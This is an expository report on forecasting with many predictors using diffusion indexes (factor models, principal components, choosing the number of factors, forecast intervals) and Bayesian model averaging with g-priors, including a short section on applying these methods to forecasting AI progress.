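# Forecasting from many predictors with diffusion indexes and Bayesian model averaging, and its use for AI progress

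## Predicting one series from hundreds of candidates

Forecasting with many predictors is a problem in statistics and econometrics where a forecaster has hundreds of series that might help predict another, but too few past observations to estimate how much each one matters. Economists ran into it early because statistical agencies publish thousands of monthly series on output, jobs, prices and credit, but the postwar record covers only hundreds of months. This report covers two ways to handle the problem. Diffusion indexes compress the candidates into a few summary series and forecast from those. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines forecasts from many models, weighting each model by how well the data support it.

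For a long time, most statistical forecasts used only a handful of predictors, while large numbers of predictors were left to human judgement and big structural models of the economy (Stock and Watson, 2006, *Forecasting with Many Predictors*). Choosing a handful is difficult because several series can measure the same thing. If real economic activity helps to predict inflation, for example, a forecaster must still decide whether to measure it by the unemployment rate, capacity utilisation, or the gap between actual and potential output (Stock and Watson, 2002, *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*). The dataset in the 2002 paper had 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998.

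A forecaster wants to predict the value of a series y at time T + h, where the horizon h is the number of periods ahead. The forecaster has a panel, a table of N predictor series observed over T periods. The obvious approach is a linear regression, which models y at time t + h as a weighted sum of the N predictors at time t, plus noise. Least squares picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the sum of squared errors over the past.

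### Why least squares fails

Let σ² be the variance of the noise, the part of y that no predictor explains. A forecaster who knew every coefficient exactly would still have an expected squared error of σ². Estimating the coefficients increases this error by an amount that has an exact formula under simple assumptions.

Write X for the table of past predictor values. The errors in the least-squares coefficients have covariance σ²(X′X)⁻¹, so at a new set of predictor values x they add σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x to the expected squared error. Now suppose that the rows of X and the new x are independent Gaussian draws with the same covariance matrix Σ. The average of (X′X)⁻¹ is then Σ⁻¹/(T − N − 1). Σ cancels, and the addition comes to σ²N/(T − N − 1). In total:

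expected squared forecast error = σ² × (1 + N/(T − N − 1))

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give this proof in a few lines in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) credit the result to Breiman and Freedman (1983) in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Because Σ cancels, the expected error depends only on the counts, not on correlation among the predictors.

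With ten years of monthly data (T = 120), the expected squared error is only 1.04 times the noise variance with 5 predictors, but 6.3 times with 100. With that many, a forecaster would often do better to ignore the predictors and guess the historical average of y. In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) calculates how strong the predictors must be for least squares to beat that guess on average. Her formula is for cross-sections, not time series, but it gives a sense of scale. The table applies it together with the error formula. The last column assumes that no observation has unusual influence on the fit.

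| Predictors N (T = 120) | Average squared residual on past data (σ² = 1) | Expected squared forecast error (σ² = 1) | Share of y's variance the predictors must explain to beat the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 1.72 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.3 | 84% |
| 115 | 0.04 | 29.8 | 97% |

The second column is misleading because, as N grows, the regression fits the past better while its forecasts get worse. Least squares uses the extra coefficients to fit noise. The gap remains without the Gaussian assumption. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) prove in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that the expected error of least squares at new predictor values is never lower than its expected error on fresh outcomes at the old ones, whatever the distribution of the predictors.

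If anything, the formula understates the error of least squares. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, it did so when the predictors had heavy tails and the sample was small. Tipton finds that skewed predictors reduce the efficiency of a design with 100 observations and 10 predictors by about a quarter, because a few extreme observations then dominate the fit.

Least squares fails in the same way on real economic data. *Forecasting and Now-Casting with Disparate Predictors* (Stock and Watson 2006), a talk on joint work, compared methods on nine monthly US series at four horizons, with 131 series available as predictors. Least squares with all the predictors had a mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) 2.16 times that of a plain average of many small models' forecasts, and it was less accurate than that average in all 36 combinations of series and horizon. Relative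 to the same average, the mean squared error was 1.10 for forecasts from each series' own past and 0.96 for forecasts from a few estimated factors.

Stock and Watson (2012), in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, ran a milder test and found a smaller loss of accuracy. They regressed each of 143 quarterly series on 50 summary variables, using 100 quarters at a time. One quarter ahead, the median root mean squared error was 1.11 times that of a regression on the first five variables. The formula would put the ratio near 1.4 if the other 45 variables were pure noise, so those variables probably carry a little information, or the data depart from the formula's assumptions, or both.

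The expected error of least squares is infinite when N is between T − 1 and T + 1. When N exceeds T, least squares has no unique solution, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. Belkin and colleagues show that the error comes down again as N grows if the forecaster picks the smallest coefficients that fit. By their formula, a forecast from 215 predictors and 120 observations would beat one that ignores the predictors only if the predictable part of y had about 2.3 times the variance of the noise, which is a lot to expect of an economic series a year ahead.

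### Compressing the predictors, or averaging over models

The first remedy is to reduce N without discarding any series. If a few common influences, called factors, move most of the panel, then a few principal components can stand in for all of it. A principal component is a weighted sum of the series, chosen to capture as much of their joint variance as possible. Using five such indexes reduces the estimation error to that of five predictors, but loses any useful information the compression leaves out. Sudjianto and Burakov show that going from N predictors to r lowers the expected error whenever the variance of the lost signal is below σ²(N − r)/(T − N − 1). With T = 120, N = 100 and r = 5, the lost signal can have up to five times the variance of the noise before the full regression does better. If it has a tenth of the noise variance, the full regression does better only after about 1,050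 observations, or 88 years of monthly data. Their result assumes a compression fixed in advance, but forecasters have to estimate principal components from the panel, which adds some error.

The idea of drawing on many series is older than the mathematics. At the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research institute, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns examined 487 monthly and quarterly series to see which ones began to rise at the end of recessions. They selected 71 in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938, reprinted 1961). Their ideal indicator would cover at least half a century, lead every revival by the same number of months, and never move erratically, but no series met that standard. Because any single series could mislead, they advised judging by many series from different parts of the economy. They called their list a registering device, not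 a "forecasting" machine. NBER analysts later summarised such lists with diffusion indexes, which in the original sense measure the share of series that are rising. Stock and Watson borrowed the name in 2002 for their estimated factors.

Model averaging keeps the original predictors but replaces the single big regression with many small ones, each using a few predictors. Each small regression is quick to estimate but leaves something out, and averaging them cancels part of their individual errors. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data and the forecaster's prior assumptions. There are too many possible models to fit them all, so in practice a computer samples the promising ones. Stock and Watson (2004) calculate in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* that fitting every subset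 of 130 predictors at 1,000 models a second would take about 4 × 10²⁸ years.

This averaging also pulls coefficients toward zero, because a predictor that appears in only some of the models gets only part of its full weight. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Knox, Stock and Watson's *Empirical Bayes Forecasts of One Time Series Using Many Predictors* starts its general argument for shrinkage from the classical result that least squares is inadmissible with three or more predictors, which means that some other estimator does at least as well for every possible set of true coefficients and better for some.

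*The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), the founding paper on combining forecasts, merged two separate sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to set the weights. The merged forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either original. The econometrician Graham Elliott compares combining forecasts to building an investment portfolio, where the best mix depends on the variance of each holding and on how the holdings move together. For example, if two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors with equal variance, their simple average has half the mean squared error of either one.

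### Preparing the data and keeping score

Both methods require transformed data, because the usual theory covers series that fluctuate around a fixed mean and most economic series grow. Forecasters therefore difference the series, replacing each value with its change since the previous period. For a quantity such as industrial production, they usually take logarithms first so that the difference is a growth rate. In their 2002 study, Stock and Watson differenced prices twice, which turns a price level into a change in inflation. Forecasters transform the target similarly, so for industrial production at horizon h it is the average growth rate over the next h months.

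After differencing, the forecaster standardises each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a series whose units produce large numbers would dominate the principal components for that reason alone.

Forecasts are usually compared with an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values alone. This benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds, because many series have a lot of momentum and an autoregression has few coefficients to estimate. Relative error is the method's forecast error divided by the benchmark's, so a value below 1 means that the extra series helped. Some papers divide mean squared errors and others divide their square roots, and the two ratios are easy to confuse. In the 2002 study, a forecast of industrial production a year ahead from hand-picked leading indicators had a relative mean squared error of 0.86. Taking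 the square root gives 0.93, which makes the improvement look smaller.

As the table above showed, a good fit to past data doesn't prove that a model will forecast well, so researchers rely on backtests. A backtest forecasts past periods using only earlier observations, then scores the forecasts. Stock and Watson began theirs in January 1970. Using data up to that month, they standardised the series, estimated the factors, chose the number of lags, fitted the regression and made a forecast. They then added February's data and repeated every step, continuing month by month through 1998. For the first forecast they had at most about 120 monthly observations and 215 predictors, too few observations to fit a regression on all the predictors by least squares.

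This backtest differs from a live forecast because it used figures as revised by May 1999, which nobody had in 1970. Hindsight may also have favoured the leading indicators in the comparison, which were chosen partly because they had predicted well over the previous two decades. Stock and Watson say that this overstates how well those indicators could have forecast in real time.

A structural break is a lasting change in a series' trend or in the relations between series. It can come from an agency redefining what it measures or from a change in the economy itself, like the drop in the volatility of US economic series in the mid-1980s. After a break, coefficients estimated from older observations can be wrong, however many observations there are. One defence is to use a rolling window, which keeps only the most recent observations, instead of an expanding window, which keeps them all. But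 this makes T smaller, which increases estimation error. By the error formula, cutting 480 months to 120 raises the expected squared error with 20 predictors from 1.04 to 1.20 times the noise variance.

These conventions are still in use. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) reports errors relative to an autoregression with one lag, compares rolling with expanding windows, and separates the periods before, during and after COVID-19. The choice of window didn't affect the conclusions before the pandemic and affected them only slightly afterwards. Relative errors are hard to interpret without the forecast horizon. In one set of results, the root mean squared error of the paper's method was 0.87 times the benchmark's one step ahead and 1.37 times the benchmark's twelve steps ahead.

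### From economic series to AI series

The same tools could in principle forecast progress in artificial intelligence. The series to predict might be the computation developers use to train their largest models, the amount of training data, scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), or investment in the industry. Each could also help predict the others.

These methods are hard to apply to AI progress because economists designed them for hundreds of long series. AI series are few and short, many trend steeply, and a new way of building or training models can break old relations. Even a few predictors can cause large forecast errors when T is small. With ten yearly observations, the expected squared error is 2.25 times the noise variance with five predictors and 9 times with eight. A forecaster of AI progress therefore needs compression or averaging at least as much as a macroeconomist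 does, but has far less data to estimate the indexes or weights from.

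## How diffusion indexes are built and when they are proved to work

The original diffusion index is the percentage of series that are rising. If 70 of 100 industries employ more people than last month, the index is 70. *Diffusion Indexes, Rates of Change, and Forecasting* (Moore, 1961) discusses Arthur Broida's 1955 analysis of how such indexes relate to rates of change. If all industries were the same size and each grew or shrank by 1%, an index of 70 would mean that total employment rose by 0.7% − 0.3% = 0.4%, so the index and the growth rate would contain the same information. Real industries grow and shrink by different amounts, so the index is only a rough guide to growth in total employment.

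In their 1998 working paper *Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson described their estimated factors as "akin to diffusion indexes", and they kept the name because both versions measure movement that many series share. The older index records only the direction of each series and counts every series equally. The newer one is a weighted average that also uses the size of each movement, which makes it a linear function of the data, as Stock and Watson point out. The older index discards information about size, but a single extreme observation has little effect on it. If a strike halves one industry's output, the older index counts one more falling series, whereas the strike could dominate a weighted average that month.

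### The factor model in two equations

The first equation describes the N predictors at time t:

X_t = ΛF_t + e_t

X_t is the list of N standardised series and F_t is a much shorter list of r factors. Λ is an N × r table of loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The last term, e_t, is series-specific noise. The second equation describes the series to forecast:

y_{t+h} = β′F_t + γ′w_t + ε_{t+h}

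Here w_t holds a few observed variables, usually recent values of y, and ε is the forecast error that would remain even if the forecaster knew everything else in the equation.

The individual predictors don't appear in the second equation, so they can contribute to a forecast of y only through the factors. This is a strong assumption, but it lets the forecaster estimate a few coefficients instead of hundreds.

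Classical factor analysis assumes that the noise is independent across series and over time. Economic data often violate this assumption. For example, two measures of the money supply move together even after we account for what they share with the rest of the economy. Stock and Watson's 2002 companion article, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, therefore uses an approximate factor model, in which the noise can be somewhat correlated across series and over time. Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild introduced this type of model in 1983 to study asset prices.

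A factor can also affect different series at different times. If a change in demand moves orders this month and employment next month, the model treats this month's demand and last month's demand as two factors. One underlying influence can therefore count as two or more factors in F_t. This works only if the influence stops affecting the series after a fixed number of months.

### Why averaging recovers a factor

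Nobody observes F_t, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the panel. A simple example shows why this is possible. Suppose there is one factor, and every series has the same loading on it. A fifth of each series' variance comes from the factor and the rest is independent noise:

x_it = √0.2 × F_t + √0.8 × u_it

where F and every u have a variance of 1. Any one series is a poor guide to the factor, with which it shares only 20% of its variance. But all the series respond to the factor in the same way, so the best index is their plain average. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged, with a variance of 0.2, and reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.8/N. The share of the index's variance that comes from the factor is therefore

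N(0.2) / (N(0.2) + 0.8) = N / (N + 4)

| Number of series N | Share of the index's variance due to the factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

If y depends on the panel only through this factor, a forecast from the index captures the same share of y's predictable variance. The forecast misses 40% of that variance with six series and 2% with 200. Going from 50 series to 200 raises the share captured by only 5 percentage points.

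A common share of one fifth is realistic for economic data. In Stock and Watson's panel of 215 series, the first factor accounted for 14% of the variance, the first two for 22% and the first six for 39%.

In *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, Boivin and Ng (2006) use the same kind of one-factor example to show that adding series doesn't always make an index more accurate. If 100 series are each entered twice, the panel has 200 columns, but the index is only as accurate as one built from the original 100. Near-duplicates, such as several price indexes with overlapping contents, cause a milder version of the same problem. Adding noisy series to a plain average can make it less accurate. By their formula, 40 series with a noise variance of 1 give an average with an error variance of 0.025, and adding 40 more with a noise variance of 4 raises the error variance to 0.031.

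### Building the index step by step

Real series have different loadings, and there is usually more than one factor, so a plain average isn't enough. Stock and Watson build their forecasts as follows.

1. Transform each series with logarithms and differences where needed. They made these choices by judgement, after inspecting the data and running statistical tests for trends.
2. Standardise each series.
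3. Screen for outliers. They deleted any value more than 10 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) from the series' median. For a normally distributed series, that is over 13 standard deviations, so the rule removes only coding errors and exceptional events such as strikes.
4. Extract the principal components of the panel, which serve as estimates of the factors.
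5. Choose how many factors to use, and how many past values of y.
6. Regress y at time t + h on the estimated factors and the past values of y at time t.
7. Put the latest values of the factors and of y into the fitted equation to get the forecast.

The fourth step solves a least-squares problem. The forecaster looks for the loadings and factors that together come closest to reproducing the whole panel, by minimising the average over all series and periods of

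(x_it − λ_i′F_t)²

where λ_i holds the loadings of series i. If the loadings were known, the best estimate of each factor would be an average of the series weighted by their loadings. (This holds if the forecaster scales the loadings so that Λ′Λ/N is the identity matrix.) Substituting this back into the problem leaves only the loadings to find, and the solution is a standard one from linear algebra. The loadings are proportional to the eigenvectors of the N × N matrix X′X that have the r largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a set of weights on the series, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of the resulting weighted sum. When there are more series than periods, the T × T matrix XX′ is smaller and gives equivalent factors. Either way, a computer needs no iterative search, which made the method practical for hundreds of series.

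The sixth step pairs each month's factors directly with the outcome h months later. The alternative is to model how the factors evolve and run that model forward one month at a time. Stock and Watson avoided this because it requires many more coefficients. For the 12-month forecast of industrial production that they dated January 1970, the regression used 109 pairs, matching the factors for each month from January 1960 to January 1969 with growth over the following 12 months. They then inserted the factors for January 1970 to forecast growth up to January 1971.

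For the fifth step they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a regression on how well it fits past data, with a penalty for each extra coefficient. At every forecast date they used it to choose among 84 combinations of one to 12 factors and zero to six past values of y. They also tried a version with past values of the factors and one with no past values at all.

### Why forecasts don't depend on how the factors are rotated

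The data don't determine the individual factors uniquely. For any invertible r × r matrix R, replacing the loadings Λ with ΛR and the factors F with R⁻¹F leaves the product ΛF unchanged, so the new factors fit the panel exactly as well as the old ones. Statisticians call this replacement a rotation, although R can also stretch the factors.

For example, suppose an economy has an output factor F₁ and a price factor F₂. Their sum G₁ = F₁ + F₂ and difference G₂ = F₁ − F₂ would describe the panel equally well, although neither has an obvious name. Both pairs give the same forecast, because the regression coefficients adjust to cancel the rotation. If the right forecast of y is 2F₁, a regression on the new factors gives G₁ + G₂, which equals 2F₁.

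Principal components resolve the ambiguity by convention. The estimated factors are uncorrelated and are ordered by how much of the panel's variance they explain, which leaves only their signs undetermined. Stock and Watson found that their first factor was mainly related to output and employment, the second to interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, and the third to interest rates. They warned against reading much into these relationships, because the convention determines which mixture comes first.

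Rotating the factors leaves the forecasts unchanged only if the regression includes all the factors. If a forecaster keeps the first component and drops the second, the forecasts depend on the convention used to define the factors. Penalising large coefficients also makes them depend on this convention, because the penalty varies with how the factors are mixed and scaled.

### Filling in missing observations

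Ordinary principal components require a complete panel, but only 149 of the 215 series in the 2002 dataset were complete. The other 66 started late, ended early, or had gaps, some of which outlier screening had created.

To use them anyway, Stock and Watson minimise the same sum of squared errors over the observed cells only. They do this with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between filling the gaps and estimating the factors:

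1. Estimate the factors and loadings, starting from the series with no gaps.
2. Fill each empty cell with the value that the current estimates imply, λ_i′F_t. If a series has a loading of 0.5 and the factor is 1.2 that month, the filled-in value is 0.6.
3. Compute the principal components of the completed panel.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method also lets quarterly and monthly series share a panel. A forecaster treats a quarterly series for the level of inventories, for example, as a monthly series with two of every three values missing. If the quarterly figure is an average, the algorithm also adjusts the three monthly estimates so that their average matches it. Suppose the factors imply monthly values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.5, but the published quarterly average is 0.9. The algorithm adds the difference of 0.4 to each month,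 giving 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0.

The filled-in values contain no new information about the factors. They also rest on the assumption that a series followed the same factor relation in the months when nobody recorded it, which we can't check using the observed data. If values are missing for reasons related to what they would have been, the estimates can be biased.

### Choosing the number of factors

Adding a factor always improves the fit to the panel, so the forecaster needs a rule for when to stop. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, proposed a family of criteria that became standard. One of them picks the number of factors k that minimises

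IC(k) = ln V(k) + k × ((N + T)/(NT)) × ln(min(N, T))

V(k) is the average squared residual after fitting k factors, and the second term is the penalty. With 149 series and 120 months, the penalty is 0.072 per factor, so an extra factor has to reduce the average squared residual by about 7% to be worth including.

The penalty has to depend on both N and T because the factors are unobserved and must be estimated along with their loadings. Each extra factor adds N loadings and T monthly values to estimate from a panel of NT observations, and both sets of estimates can fit noise. Bai and Ng prove that such a criterion finds the true number of factors in large panels if the penalty shrinks to zero, but more slowly than 1/min(N, T). A penalty that didn't shrink could exclude real factors, and one that shrank too fast could admit factors that only fit noise.

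Criteria designed for ordinary time series depend on T alone and can fail badly. Bai and Ng simulated panels with five factors, where noise made up half of each series' variance on average. They let each criterion choose up to eight factors and ran every design 1,000 times. The table gives the average number chosen by the criterion above, by the usual BIC, and by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has a lighter penalty.

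| Series N | Periods T | Bai and Ng's criterion | BIC using T only | AIC using T only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 60 | 200 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 100 | 40 | 4.68 | 5.17 | 8.00 |
| 20 | 100 | 3.79 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Bai and Ng's criterion works well when the number of series and the number of time periods are both at least 40. With 20 series it misses about one factor in five. With 10 series it always selects eight factors, the maximum allowed, because eight components leave only two dimensions of variation unexplained. The logarithm of the residual variance then falls too far for the penalty to offset, whether or not the extra factors are real.

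Other methods use the eigenvalues directly. In the equal-loading example above, the covariance matrix of the series has one eigenvalue of 0.2N + 0.8, and all the others are 0.8. With 200 series the largest is 40.8, far above the rest, but with six series it is only 2.0. *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors* (Ahn and Horenstein, 2013) chooses the number of factors at which the ratio of one eigenvalue to the next is largest. *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues* (Onatski, 2010) uses the fact that the largest eigenvalues due to noise cluster around a single point, while those due to factors keep growing with the panel. Onatski's estimator works well even when the noise is substantially correlated across series, which is an advantage with economic data.

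None of these methods uses y. As Bai and Ng note, a factor can affect most of the series in the panel and still be useless for predicting a particular one. The BIC in Stock and Watson's procedure is more directly suited to forecasting, because it estimates how many factors help to predict y rather than how many are in the panel.

### The consistency theorem and its assumptions

Stock and Watson's main theoretical result compares a forecast that uses the true factors and coefficients with one that uses estimates of both from the panel. They prove that the difference between the two forecasts converges to zero as N and T both grow, at any relative speed, so the second forecast's error approaches the first's.

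The proof requires both N and T to grow because the forecaster knows neither the factors nor the loadings. If the loadings were known, a regression across the N series in each month could estimate that month's factors, and the noise would average out as N grows. Estimating each series' loadings from known factors would instead take a regression over the T months, which becomes accurate as T grows. The proof first shows that the leading eigenvectors of the observed panel come to resemble those of the common part alone, and then that these eigenvectors recover the factors.

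Bai and Ng extend this result by showing that the average squared error in the estimated factors shrinks in proportion to 1/min(N, T). Having thousands of series therefore doesn't make up for having few periods.

The theorem needs these assumptions:

- Every factor reaches a substantial part of the panel. In technical terms, each factor's contribution to the average variance of the series must not vanish as N grows. Some series can be irrelevant, but a factor that moves only five series out of 500 doesn't qualify.
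- The noise is only weakly correlated across series and over time. For the average series, the sum of the absolute covariances between its noise and everyone else's has to stay bounded as the panel grows. A few related pairs are fine. But if every pair of series in the equal-loading example had a noise correlation of 0.1, the index could never share more than 71% of its variance with the factor, however many series it used.
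- The factors are stationary, meaning that they have no lasting trend and their variance doesn't change over time. This is why the procedure differences the data first. Stock and Watson left trending series for later work.
- The loadings are stable or nearly so. Each may drift a little, by an amount per period that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but many series may not shift together.
- The forecasting regression is well behaved. If the factors were observed, least squares would estimate its coefficients accurately in a large sample.

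Economic data may not meet the second condition well. Boivin and Ng examined 147 US series and found noise correlations above 0.5 for 115 of them, so the panel contains less independent information than its size suggests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how total correlation behaves as the panel grows.

The first condition is also stricter than it sounds, and researchers have tried to relax it. A factor's loadings are weak if its eigenvalue grows more slowly than N. Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, describe weak loadings as well documented in real data. They prove that several tests that compare factor forecasts with simpler ones remain valid if the loadings are at most moderately weak. Principal components are still the most common way to estimate the factors.

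The theorem doesn't bound the error for a panel of a particular size, or guarantee that factors will beat an autoregression. If the factors have little to do with y, even a forecast made with the true factors will be poor, and the forecast made with estimated factors will converge to it. When the assumptions fail, an index can be inaccurate or can track a trend or break instead of a common influence.

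### How uncertain the forecasts are

A forecaster usually wants a range as well as a single number. In *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, Bai and Ng (2006) show that if √T/N goes to zero as the panel grows, the forecaster can compute standard errors for the regression coefficients as if the factors were observed. To put an interval around the predicted mean of y, they also require √N/T to go to zero. In practice, both ratios should be small. A panel of 149 series and 120 months meets this requirement easily, with ratios of 0.07 and 0.10.

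The variance of the forecast error then has three parts:

σ² + (variance from estimating the coefficients) + (variance from estimating the factors)

The first term is the variance of ε, which more data cannot reduce. The second shrinks as T grows, and the third shrinks as N grows. If ε is normally distributed, a 95% forecast interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this total on each side of the forecast.

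In the equal-loading example, if σ² is 1, the coefficient on the factor is 0.5, T is 120, and the factor is currently one standard deviation above its mean, estimating the coefficients adds about 0.017 to the variance. Estimating the factor adds 1/N, which is 0.005 with 200 series. With six series it would be 0.17, but the formula is unreliable there because √T/N is 1.8. Noise in the six-series index would also pull the estimated coefficient down to about 0.6 of its true value.

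Adding predictors makes a diffusion-index forecast more precise, because each new series helps to measure the same few factors without adding a coefficient to the forecasting equation. In an ordinary regression, each new predictor adds a coefficient and therefore more estimation error.

In Bai and Ng's simulations, with N and T between 50 and 400, 95% forecast intervals contained the outcome 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals for the predicted mean were much less reliable, with coverage as low as 63% when the noise was correlated across series and the intervals ignored this. Ignoring the correlation barely affected the forecast intervals, because the unavoidable error ε is much larger than the error in the factors. Good coverage of outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the factors are accurate.

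Some forecasters add the series-specific part of a few important predictors to the regression, in case it contains information that the factors miss. *Confidence Intervals in Regressions with Estimated Factors and Idiosyncratic Components* (Fosten, 2017) shows that the condition on √T/N is then no longer enough and that the standard errors need adjusting.

### Choosing factors with the target in view

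Principal components summarise the panel without using y, so the forecast depends on which series the panel includes. If a researcher collects 100 price series and 10 output series, the first component will probably follow prices, even if the aim is to predict output. Boivin and Ng also point out that a factor that dominates a small panel and predicts y well can become a minor one when the panel grows, so a forecaster who keeps only the leading components may lose it.

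One remedy is to select targeted predictors before computing the components. For example, the forecaster can regress y at t + h on each candidate separately, along with past values of y, and keep only the series with clearly nonzero coefficients. Partial least squares goes further and uses y to set the weights. Its first index weights each standardised series by its covariance with the future value of y, so a series that moves a lot but has no relation to y gets almost no weight. The method then removes what this index explains and builds the next index from what remains.

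Both approaches risk finding relations that exist only by chance, a risk principal components avoid because they are computed without y. With 100 useless series, about five would pass a test at the 5% level. In a backtest, the forecaster also has to repeat the selection at every date. Otherwise, later values of y influence the index and make the method look more accurate than it is.

A forecaster can also screen the panel without using y, by dropping or down-weighting series that are very noisy or whose noise closely matches that of another series. Boivin and Ng found that factors from as few as 40 series chosen in advance often forecast as well as or better than factors from all 147.

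## How Bayesian model averaging sets its weights and what it guarantees

A diffusion index uses every series in the panel, even those unrelated to y. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) treats the choice of predictors as another unknown. Each of N candidate predictors can be included in the forecasting regression or left out, so there are 2^N possible models, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 candidates.

### From Bayes' rule to a weight

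The forecaster starts by giving every model M_j a prior probability P(M_j). Each model also needs a prior distribution for its own parameters θ_j, which are its coefficients and noise variance. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model gave to the observed data y, averaged over this second prior:

p(y | M_j) = ∫ p(y | θ_j, M_j) p(θ_j | M_j) dθ_j

A model's marginal likelihood is the average of its likelihood over all the coefficient values the prior allows, including the many that fit badly. Adding a useless predictor therefore lowers the marginal likelihood, even though it always improves the best possible fit.

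Multiplying the marginal likelihood by the model's prior probability gives the joint probability of the model and the data. Dividing by the sum of these products over all models makes the weights add up to one:

P(M_j | y) = p(y | M_j) P(M_j) / Σ_i p(y | M_i) P(M_i)

The BMA forecast is the average of the models' forecasts with these posterior probabilities as weights.

The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model would have predicted the data one step ahead. The probability of a whole series is the probability of its first value, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, use this to write the log marginal likelihood as a sum of log scores. Each score is the log of the probability density that the model gave to the next value, using only earlier data. BMA therefore gives the most weight to models that would have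 predicted well.

### The g-prior and what it controls

The prior on the coefficients can't be completely vague. A prior that spreads probability evenly over all numbers multiplies the marginal likelihood by an arbitrary constant. The constant cancels for parameters that every model shares, such as the intercept, but not for coefficients that only some models contain, so the posterior probabilities are undefined (Steel, 2017, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*).

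Most economic applications use the g-prior, which Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986:

β_j ~ Normal(0, g σ²(X_j′X_j)⁻¹)

Here β_j is the vector of coefficients in model j, and X_j is the matrix of its predictors with their means subtracted. The least-squares estimate of β_j has covariance σ²(X_j′X_j)⁻¹, so the prior covariance is g times as large. The single number g controls how far from zero the forecaster expects the coefficients to be. The prior contains as much information as T/g observations.

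This choice gives simple formulas. The estimated coefficients are the least-squares ones multiplied by g/(1 + g), so a small g means strong shrinkage. The marginal likelihood also has a closed form. Relative to a model with no predictors, it is

(1 + g)^(−k_j/2) × [1 − R_j² g/(1 + g)]^(−(T−1)/2)

where k_j is the number of predictors in the model and R_j² is the share of y's variance that they explain by least squares. The first factor is a penalty for size and the second is a reward for fit.

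Suppose T and g are both 120 and there are two correlated candidates, A and B. All four models have the same prior probability.

| Model | R² | Marginal likelihood relative to no predictors | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.10 | 45 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.08 | 12 | 0.19 |
| A and B | 0.11 | 8 | 0.12 |

Each predictor divides the marginal likelihood by √121 = 11. Adding B to A raises R² by only one percentage point, too little to offset this penalty.

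If the four models forecast growth of 2.5%, 3.0%, 2.0% and 2.8%, in the order of the table, the BMA forecast is 2.8%. Its variance is the weighted average of the models' own forecast variances plus the variance between their forecasts, which is about 0.15 here. A forecaster who used only model A would leave out the variance between forecasts and report too narrow a range.

Statisticians have suggested several values for g. Setting g = T gives the prior as much information as one observation, and in long series the weights come close to exp(−BIC/2), where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion described earlier. Another suggestion is g = N². In 2001, Fernández, Ley and Steel recommended using the larger of T and N². With 100 candidates and 120 observations, their rule gives g = 10,000.

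The choice of g has little effect on any one model's forecast but a large effect on the weights. Raising g from 120 to 10,000 changes the shrinkage factor only from 0.992 to 0.9999. In the example, it also cuts the marginal likelihood of model A relative to the model with no predictors from 45 to about 5. For a model with one predictor to match the marginal likelihood of the model with none, it needs an R² of 4.0% (a t-statistic of 2.2) at the lower g and 7.4% (a t-statistic of 3.1) at the higher one. As g grows without limit, the weight on the model with no predictors approaches one whatever the data are, a result known as Bartlett's or Lindley's paradox.

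Other priors have the same problem as the g-prior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a coefficient that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, but divides the model's probability by roughly 10 or 100. Steel warns that more data don't remove this sensitivity. He recommends, among other remedies, putting a prior on g itself so that the data help determine it.

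### The prior on model size

The forecaster also has to choose P(M_j). The simplest method gives every predictor the same prior probability w of being in the model, independently of the others:

P(M_j) = w^k_j × (1 − w)^(N − k_j)

With w = ½, all models are equally probable. Because there are far more medium-sized models than small ones, this choice strongly favors medium sizes. With 100 candidates, the expected number of predictors is 50, and the probability of ten or fewer is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

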